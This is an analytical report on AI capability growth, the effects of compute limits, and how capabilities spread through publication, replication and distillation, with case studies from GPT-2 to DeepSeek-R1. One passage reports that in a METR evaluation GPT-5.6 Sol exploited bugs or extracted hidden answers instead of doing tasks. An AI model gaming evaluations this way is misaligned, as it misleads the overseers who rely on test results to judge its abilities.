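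Part of the speed-up may come from how progress is measured. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and found that those taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. Within that range, a small gain in ability lengthens a model's time horizon a lot, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Frontier models crossed that range in about 2023 and 2024, which would have made their progress in those years look faster than it was.

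Current time horizons are less certain than their rate of growth. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a re-analysis by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), found that doubling times changed by less than 10% under every variation. But the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if METR's human testers were unusually fast or slow. An error of that size is 1.2 doublings, so on the seven-month trend it would move the milestone, and the delay from the rule, by about eight months. Cheating by models adds to the uncertainty. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how METR treated runs in which the model had exploited bugs or extracted hidden answers instead of doing the task.

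### How much compute a new method needs

Peter Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, looked for evidence on the half of the theory that the Llama and Qwen test leaves out. In a July 2025 study, he listed 36 pre-training innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 or in DeepSeek-V3. He chose those models because they were among the best open models of their time and their developers had described them in detail. For each innovation, he used the original paper to add up the operations in all its experiments and record the total speed of the hardware.

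Many of the 36 innovations took very little computation. The transformer, the design behind almost every current language model, took about 4 × 10^19 operations on a single machine with eight chips. Nine innovations took almost no operations, mostly because they were quicker ways of doing the same calculation, although testing some of them required more than a thousand chips.

Barnett then estimated that about half of the innovations would still have been possible if researchers had been limited to the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-2, a model from 2019. The share was about the same for a limit of eight H100s, the Nvidia chip that laboratories bought by the tens of thousands. He concluded that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that export controls on chips are unlikely to slow it in rival countries.

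But most of the innovations that took little computation are old. According to Barnett's table, a cap of 10^22 operations would have allowed 24 of the 36 innovations, but only one of the eight from 2024. Multi-token prediction, a 2024 method in which a model learns to predict several pieces of text at once, used almost ten thousand times as many operations as the transformer. Excluding innovations that took almost no computation, the number of operations used grew about 2.5 times a year. If that continues, the median innovation in 2028 will take about 10^24 operations and hardware equal to a thousand H100s. Barnett accepts that a cap at those levels might slow progress, even though it would be 10 to 100 times below what developers used to train frontier models in 2025.

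### Reconciling the two results

Barnett counted the compute behind successful, published experiments, while Whitfill and colleagues model the whole experimental budget, including failed experiments. Suppose one test of a new method takes 10^20 operations and one test in a hundred succeeds. A cap of 10^21 operations on each project would block none of the discoveries. Halving the laboratory's total budget would halve the number of tests, and therefore the number of discoveries unless the researchers became better at choosing what to test.

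AI methods would probably still improve if compute were scarce. Barnett points out that the leading laboratories have had plenty of compute, and that scarcity would push researchers towards smaller experiments and methods suited to smaller models. But his study leaves out the later work of checking that a method still helps at larger scale, the closed models of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and all post-training. It also counts the transformer and a minor efficiency improvement as one innovation each, so half of the innovations could account for much more or much less than half of the progress.

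The two studies also have different subjects. Barnett's is algorithms alone, while the horizon depends on training compute as well. Even if a cap left algorithmic progress untouched, it would slow the frontier by holding back C. The estimates of Whitfill and colleagues make it possible to calculate how much, starting again from 16 hours and a seven-month doubling time:

| What happens | Doubling time | Wait for a one-month horizon | Delay |
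|---|---|---|---|
| Compute and algorithms keep growing as before | 7 months | 24 months | none |
| Compute growth halves, algorithms improve as before | 9.4 months | 32 months | 8 months |
| Compute growth halves, algorithms slow in proportion | 14 months | 47 months | 24 months |
| Training compute stops growing, algorithms improve as before | 14.5 months | 49 months | 25 months |

Halving compute growth would probably cause a delay of between 8 and 24 months. The lower figure assumes that slower compute growth would not slow algorithmic progress at all, which goes further than Barnett's own conclusion. The higher figure assumes that only compute limits the search for better methods. Neither figure supports the view that limiting compute would be useless. Even an 8-month delay would be longer than many estimates of how far open-weight models trail the frontier.

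The last row resembles a rule that freezes the size of final training runs but does not limit experiments. Whitfill and colleagues, following an Epoch AI estimate for OpenAI, assume in one of their calculations that final training takes only about a tenth of a developer's research compute. A law that counts operations in final training runs would therefore not cover most research compute, yet on this arithmetic it could still make each doubling take twice as long. A freeze might slow progress further if some new methods pay off only in larger models, because nobody could then discover or use them.

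### Progress that training limits miss

Even a strict limit on training would leave other ways to improve AI systems. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, sorts these into three kinds. A user can let a model think for longer or try many answers. An engineer can build a system around it, with tools, instructions and several copies working together. An organisation can give it something its developer never had, such as a government's classified data.

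These gains can be large. One technique for combining many attempts raised a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 to the level of OpenAI's much larger o3-mini. Google DeepMind's Big Sleep, which gave a language model a code browser and a debugger, was the first system of its kind to find a previously unknown software flaw. Such methods are cheap compared with pre-training, and anyone who knows how they work can copy them.

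Gains made after pre-training also weaken laws that use training compute as a trigger. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that this threshold would identify the wrong models if pre-training stopped driving progress. The Act counts cumulative training compute, which might include post-training but would hardly include the compute a customer uses to run the finished model. Caputo's fear that pre-training had already stopped producing gains was a premature reason to expect slower progress, since the horizon doubled faster after 2023 than before. But his warning about the threshold still applies if progress comes from sources the Act doesn't count, however fast it is.

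A limit on how many chips a developer can have would be harder to avoid. Longer thinking, extra attempts and teams of agents all take computing time, and a developer with a fixed number of chips has to take that time from experiments, training or serving customers.

### When AI does the research

In the main version of their model, Whitfill and colleagues assume that only compute limits the search for better algorithms, so extra researchers, human or artificial, add nothing. This rules out what they call a software-only singularity, in which AI improves its own software faster and faster on a fixed stock of chips. Barnett's findings rest on a related assumption, because his catalogue records how much compute human researchers used. AI researchers might choose their experiments better and need less compute for each discovery, in which case a cap on compute would slow progress even less. Or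 they might have so many ideas that the compute to test them became the main constraint, and a cap would slow progress more.

An appendix to the slowdown model adds researchers as a second input. OpenAI's staff had been growing about 1.6-fold a year. If that growth continued, halving the growth of compute would slow the horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%. The change is small because hiring people is slow, whereas AI systems can be copied quickly. If the effective research workforce grew fivefold a year, the same equation implies that algorithms would improve about 3.4-fold a year even with compute growth halved. The delay in the worked example would then shrink from 24 months to about 8.

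By late 2026, AI was doing much of the work in AI research but had not taken it over. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed without help 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, noted that the agents' performance was uneven, since they failed at 75% of the coding tasks for the software that runs finished models.

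An agent that succeeds at 46% of tasks is still far from replacing a researcher. If a project consists of four such tasks, and each has to succeed before the next can start, an agent working alone finishes about one project in 22. People prevent such failures by stepping in. According to Fortune (2026), more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully needed at least one human intervention. An earlier report, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), announced in September that OpenAI had met its goal of an automated research intern and was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It added that people still set the research priorities, and that overall progress would probably not keep up with the company's measures of agent use.

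Models appear to be weakest at judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met Epoch AI's standard for its employees on Epoch AI's own work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, found that at 80% reliability, horizons extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 times as long as those from OpenAI's internal results. This gap is a strong reason not to read a one-month horizon as a month of ordinary research, since METR's tasks are self-contained and have answers that a computer can check.

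But AI can break the assumption just by making researchers faster, without replacing them. In a METR pilot, people had eight hours to speed up a program that trains a model, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports that those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others reached in eight. This was one task with an easily measured result, the kind AI does best.

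The broadest evidence comes from inside Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a METR assessment which found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought that AI's own contribution to research probably accounted for most of the increase. Outsiders cannot check this properly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. If the estimate is even roughly right, though, compute was not the only limit on progress, and the strict version of the slowdown model was already out of date.

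METR (2026) judged it unlikely that Claude Mythos 5.2, which it tested in September, could fully automate AI research. In *Updates from METR report*, Tom Davidson (2026) concluded that full automation was closer than he had thought, but he was much less sure that progress would then keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips. A doubling of speed without a compute bottleneck rules out the strongest claims that compute limits everything, but a bottleneck could still appear later, when AI can propose experiments far faster than the chips can run them.

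AI systems that do research also need chips. In October, the median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices. A limit on a laboratory's total compute would therefore restrict these systems as well as its experiments, although better algorithms would steadily get more work out of each chip. A rule that counts only training operations would not limit their work on the next model. Without any rule, the worked example reaches a one-month horizon between the summer of 2027 and May 2028, close to OpenAI's target date for an automated researcher. If the company meets that target, a compute limit that starts later will have to slow research that no longer depends on hiring people.

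## How capabilities spread through publication and independent replication

A cap on chips would affect how quickly the frontier advances. Once a developer reaches a new capability, the amount it discloses partly determines how long it remains the only one to have it. AI companies have tried several degrees of secrecy since 2019, so there is some evidence of how long each one kept others from catching up.

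A rival can match a laboratory's new capability in three ways without obtaining its model. It can repeat the work from a published paper, code or data. It can see a public demonstration that the capability is possible and worth paying for, then work out the method itself. Or its own research may already be so close that the next small step gets it there. Keeping papers secret blocks the first route, but it does little to block the second, because a company has to show a product to sell it, and nothing to stop rivals who were already close.

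### GPT-2 and its student copies

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write coherent paragraphs, but released only the smallest of its four sizes. The company worried that people would use the larger ones to produce fake news, impersonate others by email and fill social media with abuse. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) gives the release schedule: 124 million parameters (or weights) in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. In February OpenAI also published a paper on the method and the code for the model's structure, but withheld the training code, the data and the larger sets of weights.

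The published method turned out to be easy to follow. *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Toby Shevlane's doctoral thesis based on 42 interviews with AI researchers, describes how Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Munich, spent about 200 hours of his vacation rebuilding the largest model. Leahy had never worked with this type of model or with the software and chips he used. He estimated that OpenAI's published code was about 80% of what he needed. Google gave him the computing, worth around $43,000, for free.

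In June 2019 Leahy announced that he would put his copy online unless somebody changed his mind. A call with OpenAI's head of policy did not quite persuade him. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute then told him that releasing this particular model would do little harm, but that the field needed a habit of letting people take their time with models that might be dangerous. Leahy agreed at once and did not release his copy. The copy was also worse than he had thought. In *Addendum*, a short note on his own tests, he admitted that he had let training data leak into the evaluation and had used metrics whose mathematics he did not understand.

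Rather than wait for the official release, two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released a full-size copy of GPT-2 on 22 August 2019 that anyone could download. Their write-up, *OpenGPT-2*, puts the cost of training it at about $50,000 and notes that the two students had no previous experience in language modelling. They adapted the code of Grover, a similar model that academics in Seattle had built in about two months to study machine-written propaganda. In tests of how well it predicted text, their copy did slightly worse than the largest GPT-2 and better than the second largest.

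The students told Shevlane that they used $500,000 worth of free computing because they trained ten versions, of which the first was the best. Gokaslan thought that someone willing to let training run for more than a month could have trained a model for under $10,000.

Google had a commercial reason for its generosity. For a while its chips were by far the easiest to train this kind of model on, and every paper that used them was an advertisement. Nvidia, the rival chipmaker, responded by publishing Megatron, software for training even larger models on its hardware. Neither company had much reason to care about OpenAI's release schedule, although Nvidia held back the weights of its 8.3-billion-parameter model, apparently to avoid bad publicity.

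The start-ups Hugging Face and AI21 Labs both waited for OpenAI before releasing anything larger. AI21 did so out of respect for colleagues whose fears it did not share. In August 2019 OpenAI wrote that coordination was "difficult, but possible", and that it had talked to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, none of which had yet made a full-size copy public. Students at Brown University released one within days.

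Shevlane calls the staged release a partial success because about four to seven months passed before someone with bad intentions could have downloaded a comparable model. OpenAI's academic partners used those months to test how convincing the model's text was. In November, OpenAI reported that readers had given the full model a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the next size down. The company had found no strong evidence of misuse by then. This lack of evidence may mean that the delay gave people time to prepare, or that GPT-2 had never been very dangerous.

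### GPT-3 and the 23 months

In May 2020, OpenAI announced GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. The company again published a detailed paper, but this time it released no weights, not even for a small version, and let customers use the model only through its servers.

The fullest account of what happened next is Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a study that Ben Cottier finished in December 2022. He looked in detail at nine models and interviewed or wrote to about 30 experts. To decide which models to count as equivalents, he defined a "GPT-3-like model" as one that

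- uses its whole network for every piece of text, where some designs switch on only a part
- learned by predicting the next piece of text from the ones before it
- took at least 10^23 operations to train (GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23).

Seven of Cottier's nine models qualify. The definition is based on the number of operations, not ability, so a developer could meet it by wasting compute. Cottier checked test scores separately. He counted a model as a true replication only if it had the same design, was trained from scratch, and had results within 2% of the original on the same benchmarks.

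By that standard, the first success was OPT-175B, which Meta published in May 2022, 23 months after the GPT-3 paper. It only just passed, with an average accuracy about 2% lower than GPT-3's across 14 benchmarks. Cottier later noted that OPT-175B was very likely a good deal worse than GPT-3 overall. Meta also gave the weights only to researchers who applied. In mid-November 2022, Cottier was 90% confident that no model clearly better than GPT-3 was available for anyone to download. On this stricter test, the interval was more than 29 months.

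The best-funded laboratories needed much less time. DeepMind had trained Gopher, a better model than GPT-3, seven months after the GPT-3 paper came out, and Google took roughly 18 months. The seven-month lag is therefore the one to use when assessing competition at the frontier, and the 29-month lag when assessing what a criminal could run on his own machines.

These intervals all start from the GPT-3 paper, but Cottier's rough guess is that the model had finished training seven months earlier. Meta had OPT-175B ready about four months before publishing it. The interval between finished models was therefore about 26 months for Meta and about 14 for DeepMind.

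### Compute, engineers and the will to copy

Cottier concludes that compute was the largest obstacle. He estimates that OpenAI's final training run cost about $12 million in compute, and the whole project about $49 million, including failed and preliminary runs. His range for the total is $15 million to $130 million. He estimates that compute costs 16 times as much as salaries in the average project of this kind. Collecting the raw text for GPT-3 cost less than a million dollars.

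Two years later Meta paid far less, perhaps $1.7 million for the final run and $6 million in all. Most of the saving came from a new generation of Nvidia chips that could be up to six times as efficient for this work. A two-year delay is thus partly a wait for the price to fall. At first only a handful of companies could afford a copy, but by the end of those two years a well-funded start-up could too.

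Engineering skill was the second obstacle. The weights of GPT-3 take up about 350 gigabytes at the usual precision, and the best chip of 2022 had 80 gigabytes of memory, so even running the model meant splitting it across at least five chips. Training needs far more memory, and hundreds of chips must keep exchanging partial results for weeks without breaking down. Few people had done this, and Cottier estimates that a team needed at least two years of collective experience with models of more than a billion parameters.

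Skill and money could partly replace each other. He thinks that with about $2 million for compute, only the top three to seven laboratories had the people and machines to copy GPT-3, because almost everything had to work the first time. With about $10 million, four people with that minimum of two years between them could have managed it, since they could afford mistakes. Skill matters more here than salaries suggest, because the low cost of those four people doesn't help a group that can't hire them.

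Cottier was 85% confident that in those two years no university, very small company, independent group or government laboratory had built a publicly known GPT-3-like model by itself. EleutherAI, an online research collective, came closest. Leahy, who had decided against releasing his GPT-2 copy, helped to found it with the aim of replicating GPT-3. In February 2022 it released GPT-NeoX-20B, which had 20 billion parameters and clearly weaker results. Cottier counts this as an unsuccessful replication attempt, and thinks it fell short because EleutherAI could not get enough chips. A cloud company had been lending it hardware for free, but had a limited budget during a global chip shortage.

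A member of EleutherAI replied that the group had chosen not to build a full replica. The two accounts are compatible, because a group short of chips has a good reason to choose a smaller model. But if the reply is right, only one organisation, Meta, made a determined attempt to copy GPT-3 exactly, and its project lasted 78 days. Nobody who could afford the work started it until most of the 23 months had passed. The interval is then a poor measure of how hard GPT-3 was to copy, because it depended at least as much on how few organisations wanted an exact copy and had the money to make one.

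Most of the capable developers wanted a variation on GPT-3 rather than an exact copy. Cottier found nine other GPT-3-like models that preceded OPT-175B, and he classes all of them as incremental research, meaning a modest change to a known method. Naver, the South Korean internet company, built a Korean model within a year. AI21 Labs gave its model a larger vocabulary, and DeepMind's Chinchilla used its training compute more efficiently. An exact copy wins a company no customers and is hard to publish, so developers had more to gain from a variation. None of the nine developers made its model's weights widely available, so the capability spread among companies but not to the public.

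### What the demonstration was worth

Google and DeepMind already had the engineers, data and chips to build a model like GPT-3. According to Cottier, they lacked the knowledge of how useful it would be and how predictably language models improve with size, which they gained from GPT-3. His best guess is that knowing about GPT-3 sped up both laboratories' work on large language models by six months, with a range of one to 18 months. He also estimates, by extrapolating from the compute used for earlier models, that GPT-3 arrived about 11 months before anyone would have expected a model of its size.

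Cottier's evidence for the six-month estimate is thin. A senior DeepMind researcher told him that GPT-3 had added "an organizational push" to plans that already existed. A former Google engineer said that her colleagues had found it impressive but not surprising. Cottier's wide ranges are justified, and the true effect could have been a few weeks.

The GPT-3 paper attracted little attention at first. OpenAI had deliberately written it in a dull style and had not promoted it with a blog post. For six weeks, Google searches for GPT-3 ran at 1 or 2% of their later peak. Then, in July 2020, early customers began to post examples of the model writing working computer programs, and searches peaked within about two weeks. A company that sells access to a model but keeps the weights on its own servers still gives daily demonstrations of what the model can do.

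Published code and data mostly spread capabilities to developers who were behind, such as Meta and EleutherAI. OpenAI's demonstration of how well its model worked also helped the leaders, so it probably moved the frontier forward as well. If OpenAI had published all its code in 2020 but concealed how well the model worked, followers would have learned a lot, but DeepMind would have learned little.

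### Delayed publication

Cottier estimates that OpenAI could have published the GPT-3 paper about four months earlier than it did, and that DeepMind could have published the Gopher paper about nine months earlier. He thinks both companies waited partly to delay wide access to a powerful model. He also thinks both delays significantly slowed the spread of similar models, but he did not estimate the effect precisely.

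Holding back a result delays its spread only until someone else reveals an equivalent one. Cottier estimates that if OpenAI's papers had not appeared, another developer would have needed about six more months to discover a model comparable to GPT-3 or the regularities behind it. OpenAI had already waited four months before publishing, so by this estimate it could have delayed the spread by about ten months in total, more than twice as long as it did.

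People at OpenAI believed at the time that the race to publish GPT-3 was close. A senior employee recalled the months of waiting as nerve-racking, because it would have been very damaging if somebody else had published first. Cottier suspects that the race was less close than they thought, but he does not have enough evidence to be sure. Simultaneous discovery, which the general argument for inevitability relies on, seems to have played little part here, since nobody announced a GPT-3-like model until a year after the paper.

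DeepMind's longer delay probably achieved less per month. Gopher was better than GPT-3, but researchers had known since 2020 that such models were possible, and Naver, AI21 Labs and several Chinese groups announced their own large models while Gopher was still unpublished. Delaying publication works best when nobody else expects the result, and is much less effective once several groups are working on the same thing.

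### The diffusion cascade

A model's capabilities can also spread when its developer never releases it. As developers publish tools, data and smaller models, each one makes the next replication easier, until others can build the unreleased model themselves. Cottier coined the term "diffusion cascade" for this process.

Several groups used tools from the GPT-2 episode to copy GPT-3. Nvidia had based its Megatron code on the design of GPT-2, and in 2021 its researchers added methods for splitting a model across thousands of chips. Meta used the code for OPT-175B, AI21 Labs for its own large model, and EleutherAI for GPT-NeoX-20B. BigScience, an international collaboration, used it for BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model trained on a French public supercomputer. EleutherAI also assembled the Pile, a large public collection of text, and Meta used part of it to train OPT-175B.

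Cottier estimated the separate contributions, and most of his estimates are small. Knowing the training settings OpenAI had disclosed, such as how strongly each example changes the weights, saved a copier about 8% of the compute. The lack of published training code delayed EleutherAI by about two months, and Meta by only two weeks because it had more engineers. The lack of a ready-made dataset delayed EleutherAI by about another month.

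Each of these is a guess with a wide range, but together they suggest that keeping any single item secret delays followers by weeks, and mostly delays the weakest ones, because a rich company can replace whatever is missing. Many organizations also contribute to the spread. OpenAI could keep its training software private, as it did with GPT-3, and Nvidia would still publish an equivalent because it wanted to sell chips.

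### Pictures, proteins and reasoning

Later copies came much faster. In April 2022, OpenAI announced DALL-E 2, which makes pictures from written descriptions. It published a paper on the method but withheld the weights and training data, and it admitted users gradually from a waiting list. Four and a half months later, on 22 August, the start-up Stability AI released the weights of Stable Diffusion, which could make comparable pictures. Stability AI had planned to offer hosted access for a while before publishing the weights, but Solaiman notes that they leaked 12 days after the hosted release.

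Stable Diffusion was based on a method that academics in Munich had published in December 2021, before anybody outside OpenAI had seen DALL-E 2. The method does most of its computation on a compressed version of the picture, which greatly reduces the computing needed. A volunteer group, LAION, had collected the billions of captioned pictures used for training. To read the written description, the program used CLIP, a model whose weights OpenAI had released. This is the clearest case of a group that was already close to building such a model on its own. DALL-E 2 may have increased the demand for one, but withholding the details of how DALL-E 2 was made could hardly have delayed a model that was made differently.

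Stable Diffusion was also cheap to train. Stability AI's founder put the market price of the computing at about $600,000, a tenth of what Meta spent on its copy of GPT-3. The finished model ran on a good home computer.

AlphaFold 3 shows how far other groups can get with only a published description of a system. Google DeepMind presented it in *Nature* on 8 May 2024. It predicts the shapes that proteins form with DNA, RNA and the small molecules that make up most drugs. The article included detailed step-by-step descriptions of the algorithm but no code or weights. Scientists could use a free website, but it limited daily jobs, banned commercial use and restricted the choice of molecules. More than a thousand scientists signed a letter of protest because *Nature* normally expects authors to share their code, and the company promised to release the code within six months.

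Baidu, the Chinese technology company, released its own version of AlphaFold 3 in August, without waiting for Google DeepMind's promised release. A San Francisco start-up released Chai-1 on 9 September, with weights that academics could download. Google DeepMind made its release on 11 November but gave the weights only to academics who asked. A few days later, a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology released Boltz-1, with code and weights that companies could also use. On standard tests, the three other models came close to AlphaFold 3, though results varied somewhat by type of molecule.

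Training a model of this kind takes one or two hundred chips for a few weeks, which cost hundreds of thousands of dollars to rent. Most of the training data is in structural biology's public databank. The algorithm had also been published, so a small team needed only time to build its own version. Drug companies were eager for a version they could legally use, so the first team to finish stood to make money.

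OpenAI withheld much more about o1, a reasoning model it announced on 12 September 2024. It published scores and a short explanation, saying it had trained the model by reinforcement learning, rewarding successful reasoning, and that results kept improving with more of this training and with more time to reason. OpenAI published no paper on the method and hid the model's raw reasoning even from paying customers, partly to stop competitors from learning from it.

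Ten weeks later, on 20 November, the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek showed a preview of a similar model. On 20 January 2025 it released DeepSeek-R1, with its weights and a paper explaining how it had trained the model. R1 solved 79.8% of the problems in a well-known American mathematics competition, against 79.2% for the full version of o1, and scored a few points lower than o1 on graduate-level science questions. DeepSeek later reported that the computing for R1's reasoning training cost about $294,000, in addition to roughly $5.6 million for the final training run of the base model. Neither figure includes experiments or staff.

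Rivals learned from OpenAI's announcement that the approach worked and roughly where to look. DeepSeek was well placed to use the hint because it had published its own reinforcement learning method for mathematics in February 2024. After R1 came out, OpenAI's head of research wrote that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1. OpenAI has also accused DeepSeek of distilling its models. If that is true, copying as well as research helped DeepSeek release R1 four months after the announcement.

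Within days, a group at Berkeley had used R1's training method on a very small model, which learned to check and correct its answers in a number puzzle. The computing cost less than $30. The model could do little else, so the group had reproduced R1's technique but not its capability. Still, the technique was what other developers had been missing.

### Why the intervals differ

The table gives the first close equivalent that at least some outsiders could download.

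| Original model | What its developer withheld | Equivalent | Interval | Compute cost of the equivalent | How close it came |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, February 2019 | Larger weights, training code, data | OpenGPT-2, August 2019 | 6 months | About $50,000 for one run | Slightly worse |
| GPT-3, May 2020 | All weights, training code, data | OPT-175B, May 2022, for approved researchers | 23 months | About $6 million in all | Within 2% on benchmarks, probably worse overall |
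| DALL-E 2, April 2022 | Weights, data | Stable Diffusion, August 2022 | 4.5 months | About $600,000 | Different design, comparable pictures |
| AlphaFold 3, May 2024 | Weights, code | Chai-1, September 2024, for non-commercial use | 4 months | Probably some hundreds of thousands of dollars | Similar accuracy |
| o1, September 2024 | Weights, method, raw reasoning | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 4 months | About $6 million for the final runs | Similar scores |

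The cost of training explains part of the pattern. Three of the four quick cases cost less than a million dollars to train, while GPT-3 cost several million at a time when very few groups had spent that much on one model. The best comparison is between GPT-2 and GPT-3, because the same company published a similar amount about the method both times. GPT-3 needed roughly a hundred times as much compute, and the interval before replication was almost four times as long.

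But R1 also cost millions, and it took four months. DeepSeek had already built a large base model and a team that knew how to train one, for reasons of its own, and the reasoning training was a comparatively cheap stage on top. The amount a follower has to spend after the announcement seems to matter more than the total. Followers also start with more of the engineering already in place. Training across hundreds of chips was a rare skill in 2020, but by 2024 dozens of companies had it and Nvidia's tools were free.

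Commercial interest changed even more. In 2020 hardly anybody was making money from language models, and most organisations that could have copied GPT-3 had other plans. By the time OpenAI announced o1, ChatGPT had shown how large the market was, and every major developer saw the announcement as a threat. Meta needed 78 days for OPT-175B, which suggests that GPT-3 could also have spread much faster if a few rich companies had felt as threatened in 2020 as they did in 2024.

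Five cases are too few to separate these causes, and the sample is biased because people remember the cases in which somebody produced an equivalent. OpenAI announced GPT-4 in March 2023, and the first open-weight model broadly equal to it, the largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, appeared 16 months later, in July 2024. Commercial interest was intense throughout, so that interval is a better guide to how long an expensive model can stay ahead of open ones when many companies are trying to catch up.

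### The retreat from publication

With GPT-4, OpenAI stopped explaining how it built its models. Its March 2023 technical report ran to about a hundred pages but did not disclose the model's size, design, data, training method or compute. OpenAI cited competition and safety. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told a reporter that the company had been wrong to share its work openly in earlier years.

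Cottier had predicted this a few months before. He was 70% confident that Google, DeepMind and OpenAI would on average publish less, because their commercial reasons for secrecy would grow with the value of the models. Google DeepMind also became more secretive. It released the code of AlphaFold 2 with the paper in 2021, but in April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that it was holding back strategically important papers on generative AI for six months. The leading American laboratories still publish a good deal about safety testing and what their models can do, but very little about how they train them, so Peter Barnett, for example, relied on open models for his catalogue of training innovations.

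Frontier progress did not visibly slow when leading labs published less. If they had depended heavily on one another's papers, progress should have suffered after 2023, but METR's time horizons grew faster. They might have grown faster still with open publication. The comparison proves little either way, because spending also rose enormously in those years and people who change jobs carry methods with them.

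The retreat from publication means that others can no longer copy the newest American models the way two students copied GPT-2. The other two mechanisms of spread remain. Customers can still see what each new model can do, and more developers than before are only a few steps behind. Cottier also expected the secrecy to provoke a reaction. He gave a 70% chance that over the following five years at least one developer would stay within a year of the leaders and want to give its capabilities away, as DeepSeek has done. OpenAI kept the method behind o1 secret, which gave it control of that knowledge for 130 days, until a rival worked out and published an equivalent.

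## How capabilities leave a laboratory through outputs, weights and staff

Working out a method independently, as DeepSeek seems largely to have done with o1's, takes longer than getting the capability from a laboratory that has it. A follower can train on the stronger model's answers, obtain its weights, or hire somebody who helped to build it. Obtaining the weights transfers the whole capability, whereas training on answers transfers only part of it, and American and Chinese companies now argue about how much.

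### Learning from a stronger model's answers

In distillation, a trailing developer sends a list of tasks, such as programming problems, to a stronger model (the teacher), usually through the same paid service that other customers use. It saves the answers, with any reasoning the service shows, and throws out the bad ones. It then trains its own model (the student) to predict the saved text piece by piece. After enough examples, the student can solve similar tasks that the teacher never answered.

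The original form of distillation was more powerful. In 2015 Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean trained small models on the probabilities that a large model gave to every possible answer, which hold much more information than the one answer it picks. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, points out in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that commercial services don't provide enough information for this, so a lab copying a model needs its weights to do it properly.

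A stronger "teacher" model can also help train a student model without supplying answers to imitate. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes two such uses in *Adversarial Distillation* (2026). A developer can use the teacher to remove errors from training data or to grade the student's attempts during reinforcement learning. The grader must be very capable when the task is hard to check, such as converting a large program into another language.

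*The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) measured what a small student model can learn from commercial models. The student was an untuned version of Meta's Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters. The two standard tests were GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and MATH, which is much harder.

| What the student trained on | GSM8K score | MATH score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 0.76% | 1.01% |
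| Questions and final answers | 3.43% | 11.25% |
| Reasoning from Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 51.75% | 12.09% |
| Reasoning from Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.57% | 16.33% |
| Reasoning from GPT-5.4 mini | 54.78% | 14.83% |

The student model probably had much of the ability before its score rose from under 1% to over 50%. Meta's tuned version of the same model scores about 78% on GSM8K, so the untuned one may mainly have lacked practice at working through a problem and stating an answer. On the harder test, training on the teachers' reasoning raised the student's score only about 1 to 5 points more than training on questions and answers alone.

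The student also stayed well behind its teacher when the teacher was an open model with 7 billion parameters. The teacher solved 87% of the school problems and the student 57%. On MATH the scores were 62% and 15%. Frontier models are valuable for work that takes hours, uses tools and involves recovering from mistakes. An experiment with a few thousand worked maths problems is weak evidence that a student could learn to do such work from examples. The student would also need to be a large model, so the follower would still have to pay for pre-training.

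Even so, developers have trouble stopping a student model from learning what it can from a teacher model's outputs. Allouah and colleagues tested a defence that alters the teacher's text to make it less useful for training. It cut the student's GSM8K score from 57% to 34%, but the score recovered to 52% when the student gave more weight to the most useful examples. The defence also lowered the teacher's own score by five points and made it take almost three times as long to answer, so honest customers would get slower, less accurate answers even though the defence provided very little protection.

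### The accusations against Chinese companies

On 23 February 2026, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, and its terms forbid such use anywhere. The company attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. MiniMax and Moonshot mostly wanted examples of coding and tool use. DeepSeek's requests included grading tasks and prompts asking Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer.

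Anthropic said it had traced some of the traffic to particular researchers, and it caught MiniMax before the company released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during that campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

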